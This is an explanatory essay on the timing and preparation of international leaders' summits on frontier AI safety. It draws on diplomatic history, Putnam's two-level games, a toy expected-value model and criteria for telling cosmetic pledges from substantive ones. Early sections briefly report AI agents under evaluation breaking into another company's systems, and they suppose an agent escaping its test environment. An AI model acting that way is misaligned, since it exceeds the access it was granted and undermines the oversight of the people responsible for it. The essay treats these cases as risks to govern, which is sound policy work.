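# When to Hold International Summits on Frontier AI Safety, and What Must Be Agreed First

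## What is a leaders' summit on frontier AI, and what can be agreed before it?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and those about to follow them. A leaders' summit is a meeting at which heads of state or government themselves negotiate or endorse a result. Britain hosted the first global summit on frontier AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and governments plan further meetings for 2027. Governments disagree about how much their officials should settle before leaders arrive. An early meeting can put a leader's authority behind negotiations that might otherwise never begin, but it can also end in an empty statement or open failure.

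The term "frontier AI" has no single accepted definition, as *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) points out. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made at the Seoul summit in 2024, define it relatively, as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, a report for the World Internet Conference (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), uses a wider definition that includes models at the frontier of a specialised domain, as well as robots and agents (AI systems that plan and carry out multi-step tasks with little human intervention) that developers build on frontier models. The difference matters to negotiators because a model that only predicts the structure of biological molecules, for example, seems to fall under the wider definition but not the narrower one. However, *International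 AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts some models of that kind as general-purpose because biologists can adapt them to many tasks.

The main dangers that prompt leaders to meet are loss of control, cyberattack and biological misuse. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 40 experts appointed by the UN General Assembly, uses "loss of control" for cases where people have no dependable way to steer, limit or shut down an AI system that acts on its own. The United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) reports that the panel studied a breach in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI got into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The panel concluded that halting the breach gave no assurance about more capable agents. Bengio and colleagues found that criminal and state-linked groups were already using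 AI in cyberattacks, and that several developers had added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

### Summits, ministerial meetings, dialogues and expert talks

Nearly every kind of meeting took place in summer 2026, and *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes most of them. The G7 summit at Évian in June was a leaders' summit, where the heads of seven large democracies adopted declarations in their own names and discussed AI with company executives over a working lunch. A ministerial meeting is one level lower. Ministers can settle much within their own departments, but they usually need their leader's backing for anything that cuts across the whole government. G20 ministers met for two days in North Carolina in September, about three months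 before the G20 leaders' summit (U.S. Department of Commerce, *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement*, 2026).

In an official dialogue, governments exchange views through diplomats or other officials without necessarily negotiating anything. The UN held the first session of its Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, open to all 193 member states. The United States sent a senior adviser from the White House science office. Unofficial expert talks are even further from negotiation, since no participant can commit a government. Garfinkel and Heim, in *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?*, report on a small workshop of this kind held before the Bletchley summit. GovAI, a research organisation, ran it without government involvement and under the Chatham House rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not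 who said it. Participants in such talks can suggest ideas that an official could not raise without seeming to concede something.

An event can be called a summit without being a meeting of leaders. The AI for Good Global Summit, for instance, is a UN agency's yearly conference, with workshops and exhibitions. The New Delhi summit of February 2026 was a leaders' summit for some countries and a meeting of officials for others, which matters when judging whose authority backed the result. According to *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism*, the leaders of India, Brazil, France, Spain, Bolivia, Mauritius and Sri Lanka attended, while the American delegation included the director of the White House science office.

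These formats can also be used together. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) recommends an annual summit for political decisions and announcements, with smaller technical and ministerial meetings in between. The smaller meetings would check progress on earlier promises and prepare material for the next summit.

### How officials prepare a summit

Most of the negotiating happens before leaders travel. Each leader appoints a sherpa, an official who prepares the summit and negotiates its text on the leader's behalf. Sherpas meet repeatedly. The G7 Research Group lists meetings in Ottawa, Vancouver and Toronto between January and May 1995, before that year's G7 summit. The Bletchley summit had less preparation time. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pledged it in June 2023. That August, less than three months before it began, the UK government's *Experts to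 lead AI Safety Summit preparations as new funding announced* named Matt Clifford, a technology investor, and Jonathan Black, a former G7 and G20 sherpa, as its representatives to prepare the summit.

Specialists usually work alongside the sherpas. According to the Carnegie Endowment, seven working groups prepared the New Delhi summit, each with an Indian chair and foreign co-chairs. Experts' work before a summit counts as technical preparation when it deals with shared facts, definitions, thresholds and ways to check compliance.

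Negotiators develop the text in stages, which are easiest to follow in the UN climate talks because outsiders track them closely. Carbon Brief's *Interactive* sorts each topic by how far negotiators have got. At first there may be nothing on paper. An informal text setting out the parties' views comes next, followed by a draft in legal language with square brackets around whatever remains in dispute. In a typical example from the University of Bath, rich countries "[shall/should]" provide financial support. "Shall" would oblige them to pay, while "should" would only encourage them. Carbon Brief counts the brackets to gauge disagreement, though the count is a rough measure because one pair around a verb can matter more than a dozen around adjectives.

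If the negotiators remove every bracket, leaders can issue a communiqué, a joint text that all of them accept. Negotiators are often busy in the last days before a summit. E&E News' *Meet Trump's G-20 'Sherpa'* reported that President Trump's sherpa spent several days negotiating the wording before the 2017 G20 summit in Germany. When agreement fails, the host can publish a chair's statement, which binds nobody else. The United States did this on 31 October 2026, after G20 foreign ministers in Atlanta could not agree on a common text, according to The Rio Times' *G20 Heads to Miami Without a Consensus*. Long communiqués may be going out of use. In Policy Magazine's *Policy Q&A* in 2025, Peter Boehm, Canada's sherpa for the 2018 G7 summit, doubted that the G7 could still produce one by consensus.

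Officials have also drafted AI summit declarations before leaders meet. On 10 February 2026, more than a week before leaders were due to gather in New Delhi, officials at the Council of the EU circulated a revised draft of the summit's declaration. It had no bracketed alternatives, and the only blanks were for the number and names of the endorsing countries.

### Five levels of prior agreement

Prior agreement is whatever the parties have settled before leaders meet. It can range from a list of topics to a complete treaty, with five levels worth distinguishing. To see how they differ, suppose that a group of governments is considering a duty to report serious AI incidents to one another.

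*Agreement on the agenda* is the lowest level. The governments accept that their leaders will discuss incident reporting, but none has promised to support it. Even this can take bargaining, because a host has wide power to leave topics out. According to NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda*, the United States merged 16 working groups into four tracks for its 2026 G20 presidency, and large climate finance targets disappeared from the core programme.

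*Agreement on the facts* means that the governments share an account of what has happened and why it matters. In the invented case, they would accept that AI agents have broken into outside computer systems, that the damage can cross borders, and that a foreign government may hear of it too late to protect its own networks. A scientific body can help them reach this agreement, as the UN panel tried to do with its brief on the Hugging Face breach. Governments that accept the same facts may still disagree about what to do.

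*Agreement on the aims* means wanting the same result, for example that every government should learn quickly of a serious incident that could affect it. Twenty-two leaders and foreign ministers reached roughly this level of agreement in September 2026, when they signed the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). They asked governments for "shared reporting of serious safety incidents", among other things, but did not say what makes an incident serious, who must report it, or how soon. Neither the American nor the Chinese president signed.

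*Agreement on the terms* answers those questions. Each government in the example would require developers on its territory to report, within 72 hours, any case in which a model acted on outside computers without permission. It would pass the report to the other governments within two days. Some numbers might still be unsettled, but the governments would know what they were committing to.

Definitions are likely to cause the most trouble at this point. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh define an AI incident as an event that causes consequences such as injury, disruption of critical infrastructure or loss of property. Bengio and colleagues' account of incident reporting also covers failures and misuse that were only potentially harmful. If an agent escaped from its test environment without causing damage, its developer would have to report the escape under the second wording but probably not under the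 first. Other governments may have the most to learn from near misses like this.

The highest level is *agreement on the finished text and its verification*. No brackets remain, the parties have settled how they will check one another's compliance, and leaders only have to sign. A reporting duty is hard to verify because a government's silence can mean either that nothing went wrong or that somebody hid an incident. The text might therefore let inspectors examine the activity logs of a few developers each year, and protect employees who reveal an incident that their company concealed.

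Governments usually reach these levels in order, though they can skip one. Two governments might accept the same reporting rule without ever agreeing on an aim, because one fears runaway agents and the other fears foreign hackers. A nearly finished text can still have little content. The New Delhi declaration had little wording left to settle, but it repeatedly described its frameworks as voluntary.

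A substantive agreement commits a party to do something it would not otherwise do, in terms that others can check. The invented duty would be substantive for many governments. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh assessed 24 countries on the evidence available up to the end of August 2026 and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. A country whose law already required the same reports to be made and sent abroad would commit to nothing new by signing. A cosmetic outcome is a summit result that governments present as an achievement although it changes no party's behaviour. A collapse is a summit that publicly breaks up or fails to produce the result its organisers called it to produce.

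### Opening and concluding summits

Leaders hold an opening summit to start negotiations and give their officials a mandate, meaning the authority to work on a defined problem towards a defined goal. Agreeing on the agenda beforehand may be enough for this kind of summit. They hold a concluding summit to settle the last points of a negotiated text and adopt it, so at least most of the terms must already be agreed.

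The experts whom Garfinkel and Heim consulted in 2023 mostly hoped the Bletchley summit would open negotiations. They wanted a shared statement that extreme risks from AI were a global priority, first steps towards new international institutions, and a promise to meet every year. They also suggested that the summit could secure commitments from AI companies, so one meeting can open negotiations on some matters and conclude them on others.

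Much of the dispute about timing comes from judging one kind of summit by the standard of the other. Suppose leaders meet on incident reporting and publish a single page in which they recognise the problem, appoint negotiators and ask for a draft within nine months. If the summit was meant to open negotiations, it is fairer to judge it by whether the negotiators meet and the draft arrives than by whether the page creates a reporting duty. A critic could rightly call the same page empty if leaders had gathered to adopt the draft. Hosts have an obvious motive to describe a disappointing meeting as a beginning, so summits should be classified by what their hosts announced beforehand.

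### AI meetings from 2023 to 2027

There have been four global AI summits since 2023, and governments have also discussed AI in meetings between the American and Chinese presidents, in the G20 and at the UN. Britain wants to use its coming G20 presidency to build a coalition of willing countries on AI regulation, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

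- 1–2 November 2023: AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park, United Kingdom
- 21–22 May 2024: AI Seoul Summit, South Korea
- 10–11 February 2025: AI Action Summit, Paris, France
- 16–20 February 2026: AI Impact Summit, New Delhi, India
- During 2026: three meetings between Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping
- 14–15 December 2026: G20 leaders' summit, near Miami, United States
- May 2027: second session of the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, New York
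- 2027: next summit in the global AI series, Geneva, Switzerland
- 2027: G20 leaders' summit under the British presidency

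## Should leaders meet only when the terms are nearly settled?

Most experienced diplomats have said that leaders should meet only after officials have agreed on the terms, and some doubted that leaders should negotiate at all. People who favour early meetings answer that officials may never agree unless their leaders have first met and told them to try.

### A warning from the fifteenth century

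In October 1468 King Louis XI of France went to Péronne to negotiate with his rival Charles the Bold, Duke of Burgundy. He brought few attendants and relied on the duke's written promise of safety. Philippe de Commynes, the duke's chamberlain, described the visit in *The memoirs of Philip de Commines, Lord of Argenton*. Louis had earlier sent two agents to Liège to stir up a revolt against Charles, and had forgotten about them. Ministers from both sides had made good progress over three or four days of talks when Charles heard that the people of Liège had seized their bishop and that Louis's agents were among them. Charles shut the gates and kept the king in the castle. Louis got out by swearing to a peace treaty and promising to help punish the rebels he had encouraged.

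Commynes partly blamed haste. The two princes had arranged the meeting so suddenly that neither had time to warn his servants elsewhere, who went on carrying out their old orders. The same thing could happen to a modern leader if a ministry at home announced long-planned export controls halfway through the talks.

Commynes also thought that meetings between rulers of similar power did harm even when nothing dramatic happened. Courtiers laughed at the other side's clothes, one ruler outshone the other, and both eventually heard about the insults. Louis and the King of Castile, for example, had no quarrel before they met but despised each other afterwards. Commynes concluded that rulers should leave their differences to wise and faithful ministers.

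His evidence is weaker than his long experience might suggest. He lists meetings that were followed by bad relations, but he does not compare them with relations between rulers who did not meet, and some of the pairs were already rivals. He counts the meeting at Trier as a failure, and Emperor Frederick did leave without saying goodbye to Charles, but the marriage they had discussed there between their children later took place.

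### Leaders have little time to prepare

Nearly five centuries later Dean Rusk, a former State Department official and soon to be Secretary of State, repeated Commynes's advice in *The President* (1960), an essay for Foreign Affairs. He objected to presidents negotiating, though not to short courtesy visits, and compared summit diplomacy to a habit-forming drug that a careful doctor would rarely prescribe.

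Rusk thought that a negotiator who only reads out what the staff have written is of little use. A president who negotiated in person would have to know the weak points of the American position, what every other government at the table wanted, and how a deal would affect countries that were not there. If he used a vague phrase, he would have to know why it was vague and how far he could safely clarify it. He could learn all this only by neglecting his other duties. Rusk's models of good negotiation were the Japanese peace treaty and the settlement over Austria, to which individual diplomats had given the sustained attention that a president could not.

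Harold Nicolson, a British writer on diplomacy, made a similar point in *Diplomacy* (1939). A minister on a foreign visit may not have enough time for patient discussion, whereas an ambassador can call at the same foreign ministry every few weeks and use the intervals to report home and obtain instructions. The problem is at least as bad for a technical subject. A leader negotiating a duty to report AI incidents has to understand why it matters whether the rule covers near misses, and few leaders will have thought about this before their briefing.

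The obvious reply is that sherpas negotiate the details so that leaders do not have to. Rusk expected this and partly accepted it. He agreed that detailed negotiation does not happen at summits, and concluded that leaders should not treat them as negotiations. Summits could still confirm an agreement that others had reached, or keep the parties talking to put off a dangerous issue. He had less patience with agreement in principle, recalling that General George Marshall used to say it "just means that we haven't agreed yet".

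Rusk's standard seems right for a concluding summit but too strict for an opening one. Leaders deciding whether to admit foreign inspectors at all need to understand what the inspectors would see and what their countries would lose by refusing, but not details such as how long an inspector may keep a copy of an activity log. Marshall's remark is also somewhat less persuasive if the leaders name negotiators and set a date for a draft before they go home, because they will then have agreed on at least that much.

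Rusk also worried about a president's absence from Washington. He thought that delaying the decisions of June 1950 by a single day would have changed the whole situation in Korea. Absence matters less now because, as the historian David Reynolds points out, communication in the electronic age goes on all the time without direct contact. But this also means that leaders have less need to travel.

### Nobody above the leaders can repair a failure

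Most diplomats negotiate *ad referendum*, so their government must approve whatever they provisionally accept. This lets them try out ideas. If an official suggests two inspections a year and the government dislikes the idea, it can say the official went too far and continue the talks. When a president makes the same suggestion, it is already the government's position. Rusk compared a meeting of leaders to a sitting of the court of last resort, where a misunderstanding does more harm because nobody can appeal.

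He also worried about how much would depend on two people's health and temper. He described an impulsive man who might have high blood pressure facing a quick-tempered man with a weak heart, each able to unleash enormous destruction. He was clearly thinking of Nikita Khrushchev and Dwight Eisenhower. He thought it wiser to keep two such men apart until others had found common ground for them.

Leaders can, however, hand a problem back to their officials. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev parted without an agreement at Reykjavik in 1986, and their countries signed a missile treaty the next year. But a summit can also end so badly that officials on both sides stop talking. Much of the disagreement about timing depends on how much lasting damage an early failure does, which is a question of fact.

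Leaders cannot always make the final decision. An American president needs Congress for many kinds of commitment, and Rusk named the resulting caution after Woodrow Wilson, whose Senate rejected the Treaty of Versailles. Rusk thought American presidents might respond faster and more confidently from Washington than from the conference table, because in Washington they can ask their departments and the leaders of Congress what is possible. If he was right, the common argument that summits let leaders decide things on the spot does not hold for American presidents.

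### Publicity encourages bad concessions and empty words

Nicolson objected that ministers' visits raised public hopes. He also thought that a visitor who had enjoyed the host's banquets might avoid an awkward subject for fear of giving offence, or leave the most disputed point vague. He wanted agreements in "precise and ratifiable form" and believed that professional diplomats were better at producing them, partly because the public does not notice when an ambassador's routine call leads nowhere.

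Rusk compared the atmosphere of a summit to that of a football stadium, with everyone asking who is winning. A leader who fears going home as the loser can give something away to get a signature, or both leaders can sign words that commit neither of them and announce a success. Rusk thought summits tend to create two illusions, that the meeting succeeded and that one's own side won, and he considered the second worse. A writer in The Spectator traced the term "summit meeting" to a speech Winston Churchill gave in Edinburgh in 1950. He was more critical than Rusk, calling summits a gimmick by which politicians and voters persuaded themselves that there was an easy way out of the Cold War.

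Leaders also have private reasons to meet. Rusk noted that the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, announced a general election almost as soon as Eisenhower's plane had left the country. Reynolds thinks most leaders expect to break through where their officials are stuck, sense a political reward at home, and enjoy a change from domestic politics. Fehrs (2024), in *The Cold War Tango*, assembled data on when American and Soviet leaders sought meetings with each other and found that their time in office and job security mattered more than strategic or economic concerns. A leader's eagerness to meet is therefore poor evidence that the time is right for a summit.

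Preparing the terms in advance does not guarantee binding commitments. The New Delhi declaration was nearly finished before leaders gathered, and its frameworks were still voluntary. Publicity can help an agreement last, because leaders will find it embarrassing to drop a specific promise they made in public.

Nicolson accepted in *Diplomacy* that a prime minister must attend some important conferences. In July 1945, as the leaders of the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain met at Potsdam, he wrote in his Spectator column, *Marginal Comment*, that such meetings were desirable and inevitable, given how power was then distributed.

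### A date can force governments to decide

One reason to meet early is that a summit brings disputes within a government to its leader. Suppose a technology ministry wants to exchange incident reports with a rival state and the security ministry does not. Neither can overrule the other, and the country's negotiator can promise nothing until they agree. The dispute may last for years if nothing pushes it up to the leader. A summit does this because the leader will need a position by a particular day.

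One of Rusk's laws of bureaucracy was that no department can coordinate another of the same rank, because departments think it beneath them to give way to an equal. He thought the president should settle such disputes from Washington. That is possible, but a president in Washington has many disputes to settle and no particular reason to start with one about AI safety.

Laboratory research gives some support to the idea that deadlines produce agreements. Roth, Murnighan and Schoumaker (1988), in *The Deadline Effect in Bargaining*, gave pairs of people a fixed time to bargain over a prize and found that a large share of the agreements came in the final seconds. The subjects seem to have held out as long as they safely could. Governments that do the same will save their concessions for the last night of a summit, which may be long enough to settle a few open points but not dozens. The subjects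 also had no ministries to consult, so the experiments provide little evidence on whether a deadline can resolve a disagreement inside a government.

Setting a summit date does not give the parties a reason to agree. The political scientist I. William Zartman argued that a conflict becomes "ripe" for negotiation when both sides feel trapped in a painful stalemate and see a possible way out. Ripeness allows serious talks to start but does not guarantee that they succeed. On this view, leaders who are comfortable with the status quo will probably fail to agree, however close the summit date is.

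Ripeness is easier to recognise afterwards than in advance, since it depends on what leaders privately believe, and people are tempted to call any conflict ripe once the parties have settled it. The idea also fits frontier AI imperfectly, because Zartman mostly had in mind violent conflicts in which both sides are already suffering. Governments competing to build more capable AI may each think they are gaining until a serious accident happens, so waiting for the competition to harm them may mean waiting for that accident.

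### Leaders can overrule ministries and trade across issues

The Bonn economic summit of 1978, which Putnam (1988) describes in detail in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, is the best-documented example of what leaders can do for each other. The United States wanted West Germany and Japan to stimulate their economies. The Germans and Japanese complained that careful managers should not have to rescue spendthrifts, and the Germans wanted the Americans to import less oil. At Bonn, Chancellor Helmut Schmidt agreed to extra stimulus worth 1% of national output, Prime Minister Takeo Fukuda promised new efforts to reach 7% growth, and President Jimmy Carter promised to lift price controls on American oil by the end of 1980. A finance minister could not have made this trade alone, because finance ministers did not control energy policy.

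Putnam found that each government contained a powerful minority who already wanted what other governments were demanding. Officials in Schmidt's office favoured more stimulus but could not overcome the finance ministry and the central bank. Schmidt pretended to be reluctant and "let himself be pushed". In Japan, the trade ministry and its allies used American pressure against the finance ministry. One finance official attributed the result to 70% foreign pressure and 30% internal politics, while a trade official guessed half and half. American negotiators sometimes asked their foreign counterparts to press the United States harder on oil.

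The governments kept nearly all their promises. Germany and Japan passed their measures more than six months before Carter acted on oil prices, so he could have backed out. He went ahead in April 1979, after an argument inside his administration in which both sides treated the Bonn pledge as important. Putnam concedes that nobody can prove what the three governments would have done without the summit, but he thinks it very unlikely that they would have made the same changes on the same scale and at the same time.

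He explains the episode as a *two-level game*. Each leader bargains with foreign governments at one table and with ministries, legislators and interest groups at another. The agreement has to be acceptable at both tables, because people at home can refuse to approve it or carry it out. A country's *win-set*, in Putnam's terms, is the set of all agreements that would win enough support at home, and a deal is possible only if the countries' win-sets overlap.

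Suppose two countries are negotiating how soon a company must report an AI incident. One country's legislature would approve any limit of 96 hours or less, and the other's industry ministry would block anything under 72. The win-sets overlap between 72 and 96 hours, so the leaders can make a deal. If the legislature insisted on 48 hours or less, there would be no overlap, even if the leaders were friends. The second leader could make a deal possible by overruling the ministry and accepting 48 hours. But this would weaken that leader's bargaining position, because the claim that the ministry would never allow a shorter limit would no longer be credible. Putnam accordingly expects a larger win-set to make agreement more likely, but also to let the other side push the negotiator further.

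The theory also separates *voluntary defection*, in which a government breaks a promise it could keep, from *involuntary defection*, in which a leader means to keep a promise but cannot get it through at home. Japan's prime minister, Eisaku Satō, for instance, could not deliver what he had promised President Nixon about textiles. The negotiators at Bonn worried a good deal about involuntary defection, and Carter told reporters afterwards that each leader had been careful to promise only what he could deliver.

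Supporters of early summits should be cautious about using Bonn as a precedent, because negotiators had worked carefully on the agreement and the trades were already visible when the leaders arrived. Bonn is strong evidence that leaders can complete a bargain that ministries would have blocked, but much weaker evidence that they could have found the bargain without preparation.

An early meeting might help them look for one, by showing which subjects each side would be willing to link. But it might also make agreement harder. The bargaining theorist Thomas Schelling, whom Putnam quotes, pointed out that negotiators gain an advantage by showing that they cannot give way. A leader who publicly rules out a term at an early summit may find it hard to accept that term a year later. Putnam mentions that the other side sometimes asks a negotiator to secure room for manoeuvre at home before talks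 begin. This preparation is different from agreeing a text with another government, and it can go ahead even when the two governments are barely speaking.

### What leaders learn about each other in person

Governments that distrust each other struggle to show that they mean what they say. Many theorists dismiss a leader's assurances as "cheap talk", because a dishonest leader would give the same ones. They put more weight on actions that a government with bad intentions would be reluctant to take, such as destroying a weapon. Holmes (2013), in *The Force of Face-to-Face Diplomacy*, argues that this view underrates personal meetings, which make cooperation more likely by letting leaders convey information and empathise with each other. Hall and Yarhi-Milo, in *The Personal Touch*, add that in practice leaders treat their impressions of a counterpart as credible evidence of sincerity.

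The impressions leaders form of each other at summits can be badly wrong. Neville Chamberlain, who according to Reynolds pioneered modern summitry, returned from his first meeting with Adolf Hitler in September 1938 believing that Hitler would keep his word, but German troops occupied Prague six months later.

A meeting can also teach leaders something true and still leave relations worse. *Social bonding in diplomacy* (Holmes and Wheeler, 2019) describes the Vienna summit of 1961, after which President Kennedy said that Khrushchev had "just beat the hell out of me", but also that both men knew better where they stood. Holmes and Wheeler see strong evidence that Khrushchev's dominance at Vienna encouraged him to send nuclear missiles to Cuba the following year. If they are right, Khrushchev probably misjudged how Kennedy would respond under pressure, and a meeting that clarified the two countries'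 positions contributed to the Cuban missile crisis.

Holmes and Wheeler propose four conditions for a good personal bond between leaders. The leaders must be physically together, keep outsiders away, concentrate on the same thing, and share a mood. If any of these is missing, Holmes and Wheeler expect no bond or a hostile one. They draw the conditions from sociology and from research on everyday encounters, including speed dating, and offer them as propositions to test on diplomacy. If they are right, a large AI summit, with dozens of delegations and many cameras, is a poor place for leaders to learn to trust one another, and a private dinner for two would be better.

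Holmes and Yarhi-Milo (2017), in *The psychological logic of peace summits*, compare the successful Middle East talks at Camp David in 1978 with the failed ones there in 2000. They attribute much of the difference to empathy, the ability to understand what other people think and feel without necessarily sympathising with them. Leaders judge from words and expressions whether the other side is negotiating in good faith and what it might accept. When they cannot do this alone, a skilled mediator can help. This account is plausible, but the two summits differed in so many ways that comparing them cannot show how much empathy contributed.

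Holmes and Wheeler's more successful example is Reagan and Gorbachev, who came to trust each other over four summits between 1985 and 1988. If trust grows through repeated meetings, leaders have to hold the first one before there is much to sign. This supports meeting early, although the leaders would not have to negotiate. One of the short courtesy visits that Rusk recommended might work just as well, and would disappoint fewer people.

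Meetings can affect the public too. The text that Donald Trump and Kim Jong Un signed at their 2018 summit contained nothing concrete, but *Why Summit Optics May Help De-escalate Public Appetite for Conflict* (Plithides, 2021) reports that joint photographs from the summit made Americans less hostile towards North Korea. In Putnam's terms, a calmer public might enlarge a leader's win-set, the range of agreements that could win approval at home. That is speculative, because people who are less keen on conflict will not necessarily support a particular treaty.

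### A worked illustration

Nobody has reliable estimates of how often summits succeed when they are held before the terms are nearly settled. Druckman and Wallensteen (2021), in *Summit Meetings*, called the systematic study of summits "remarkably scant" before presenting their own data on meetings between American and Soviet or Russian leaders. Counting successes would not show whether preparation helps, because governments can agree in advance most readily on easy subjects. Well-prepared summits would therefore have the better record even if preparation did nothing.

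A simple model can still show what the answer depends on, though its numbers are invented. Let V be the value of an agreement and C the loss from a failed summit. Let p be the chance of success if leaders meet now, and q the chance if they prepare first. Let x be the chance that the opportunity survives the wait, since a change of government, for example, could end it. Let r be the chance that a later attempt succeeds after an early one has failed.

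If leaders meet now, they obtain V with probability p. Otherwise they pay C, but they can try again if the opportunity survives. Meeting now is therefore worth:

pV + (1 − p)(xrV − C)

If they wait, they get nothing unless the opportunity survives. When it does, they succeed with probability q and pay C if they fail. Waiting is worth:

x[qV − (1 − q)C]

Suppose that V is 100, C is 5, p is 0.1, q is 0.5 and r is 0.45. Meeting now is worth 5.5 + 40.5x and waiting is worth 47.5x, so the two are equal when x is about 0.79. If the opportunity has a 90% chance of surviving, the leaders should wait. If it has a 50% chance, they should meet now, even though the early summit has only a 10% chance of success. Meeting early gives them an extra attempt, and a failure lowers the chance of later success only from 0.5 to 0.45.

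If an early failure embitters the parties and r falls to 0.3, meeting now is worth only 5.5 + 27x. It is then the better choice only if x is below about 0.27, which means the leaders must think the opportunity is very likely to disappear. If r is above about 0.47, they should meet now even if they are certain that the opportunity will last. The best timing therefore depends heavily on how much an early failure damages later talks. Two people who agree about the value of a treaty and the chances of an early deal can still disagree about timing if one expects a failed summit to be forgotten and the other expects it to damage relations.

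The other numbers matter as well, as the following cases show. Apart from the changes listed, the values are those of the first example.

| Change to the example | Meeting now is better if x is below |
|---|---|
| None (r = 0.45) | 0.79 |
| r = 0.3 | 0.27 |
| p = 0.05 | 0.05 |
| C = 12 | No value of x |
| A second failure also costs 5 | 0.58 |
| r = 0.3, and a second failure also costs 5 | 0.23 |

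Halving p has a large effect because the early attempt's expected gain then barely exceeds its expected loss. A 5% chance of gaining 100 is an expected gain of 5, and a 95% chance of losing 5 is an expected loss of 4.75. Anyone who wants an early summit has to believe that it has a real chance of success or that failure will do little harm.

The last two rows correct an omission in the original formula, which includes the harm from a failed summit now but not from a second failure if a later attempt also fails. Including that harm makes waiting more attractive in both cases. The formula also leaves out the benefit of having an agreement sooner, which would favour meeting now and could be large for a technology that changes month by month.

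Other omissions are harder to correct with a number. The formula treats a summit as either a success or a failure, which leaves out cosmetic outcomes. It also assumes that officials will prepare while they wait, but the main argument for setting a date is that they may not prepare without one. Finally, it gives x the same value whether or not the leaders meet, although a first meeting might preserve or destroy an opportunity.

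The illustration's value of 0.1 for p might be reasonable if leaders tried to settle a whole agreement in two days with nothing prepared. An opening summit has a smaller aim and is much more likely to achieve it. The mandate it produces would have little value in itself, but would help later by raising q.

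## How can a cosmetic result be told from a real one, and what does a collapse cost?

Many summits end neither in a clear success nor in open failure, but with a text that the host calls historic and critics call empty. Four questions help to show who is right:

- Does the text name who must do what, and by when?
- Does it require more than the parties already planned to do?
- Can other governments check whether a party has complied?
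- Does it create a body, a budget or a further meeting that will outlast the summit?

### Two invented clauses

Suppose leaders want to agree on testing frontier models before companies release them. They could adopt a short clause:

> We recognise the importance of testing advanced AI, and will continue to encourage developers to share relevant information with appropriate authorities.

Or they could adopt a longer one:

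> From 1 January 2028, each of us will require developers to give our national testing institute 30 days with any model above the threshold in the annex before releasing it. The institutes will send one another their results within 10 days. Each of us will pay $2 million a year to a joint inspection team, which will examine every institute's records and report to our ministers each December.

The short clause meets none of the criteria. "Continue" adds no new obligation, and "relevant" and "appropriate" let each government decide what developers should share and with whom. With wording this loose, no government could break the promise or catch another breaking it.

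The long clause sets a date and a duty, and specifies who must carry it out. Inspectors could compare each model's release date with the day the institute received it, and their budget would let them keep working after the summit. Whether the clause goes beyond existing plans depends on who signs. A country whose law already gave its institute 30 days would newly commit only to the payment, the exchange of results and the inspections. To check what is new, a reader has to look up each government's laws and announcements from before the summit. The clause would also have no effect if the annex set a threshold so high that no model reached it.

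After an opening summit, when there are no terms to check yet, the main thing to look for is a new body or meeting. This does not make an agreement substantive, since a committee can meet for years without deciding anything. Kirton (2025) records in *G7 AI Governance* that G7 leaders at Hiroshima in 2023 told their ministers to set up a working group on generative AI. This step regulated nobody, but by the end of the year the G7 had a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers.

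Real clauses are often closer to the short one. *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) reports that G7 leaders at Évian in June 2026 agreed to the "sharing of data, impartial evaluations and common standards" for assessing AI models. The wording Bitter quotes does not specify whose data would be shared, who would evaluate the models, or any deadline. The leaders also asked an existing group of cyber experts to improve information sharing "as appropriate", so other officials at least know whom to ask for results.

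### How empty texts arise

Governments can produce an empty text without any of them wanting one. Suppose three governments are negotiating the long clause. One rejects a fixed date, another rejects foreign inspectors, and the third rejects a legal duty on developers. If each can strike out whatever it dislikes, they will end up with something like the short clause, although each objected to only one part of the long one. IEJ's *Leaders' Declaration Analysis Report* (2026), on the November 2025 G20 summit in Johannesburg, describes a trade-off between ambition and agreement in decisions by consensus.

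A summit does not necessarily produce stronger commitments when the most difficult government stays away. The United States boycotted the 2025 G20 summit in Johannesburg and told other countries not to sign a communiqué, according to SAIIA's *South Africa's G20 Presidency*, but the remaining members adopted a 30-page declaration. Kirton (2025) reports in *The Substantial Performance of the G20's 2025 Johannesburg Summit* that it contained 195 commitments, up from 136 in a draft a few weeks earlier. He judged 70% of them weak because governments mostly promised to continue what they were already doing.

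Hosts have reasons to accept this. Newspapers can more easily report that everyone signed than explain which verbs the text uses, and one South African paper called the Johannesburg text a "surprise G20 consensus deal".

Leaders can also pledge what they have already decided to do. Diplomatic Courier's *Commitments Skewing the Results at the G20* reports that by April 2010 many leaders had concluded that stimulus spending should soon give way to austerity. Two months later, at the G20 summit in Toronto, the advanced economies pledged austerity. A government that then cut its deficit kept its promise, but it might have made the same cuts without the summit.

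### Why high compliance can be a bad sign

Governments keep most of their international agreements, usually without the threat of punishment. Some scholars concluded from this that enforcement hardly matters, and that most violations come from vague treaties or weak administration. In the best-known objection, *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) imagine a school board member who finds that orchestras that rehearse little make no more mistakes in concert than those that rehearse often. She decides that rehearsals are a waste of money, but the orchestras that rehearse less may have chosen easier music.

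Downs and his co-authors define the *depth* of an agreement as how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Governments choose their treaties and can choose shallow ones, which are easy to keep, so high compliance may show only that they promised little.

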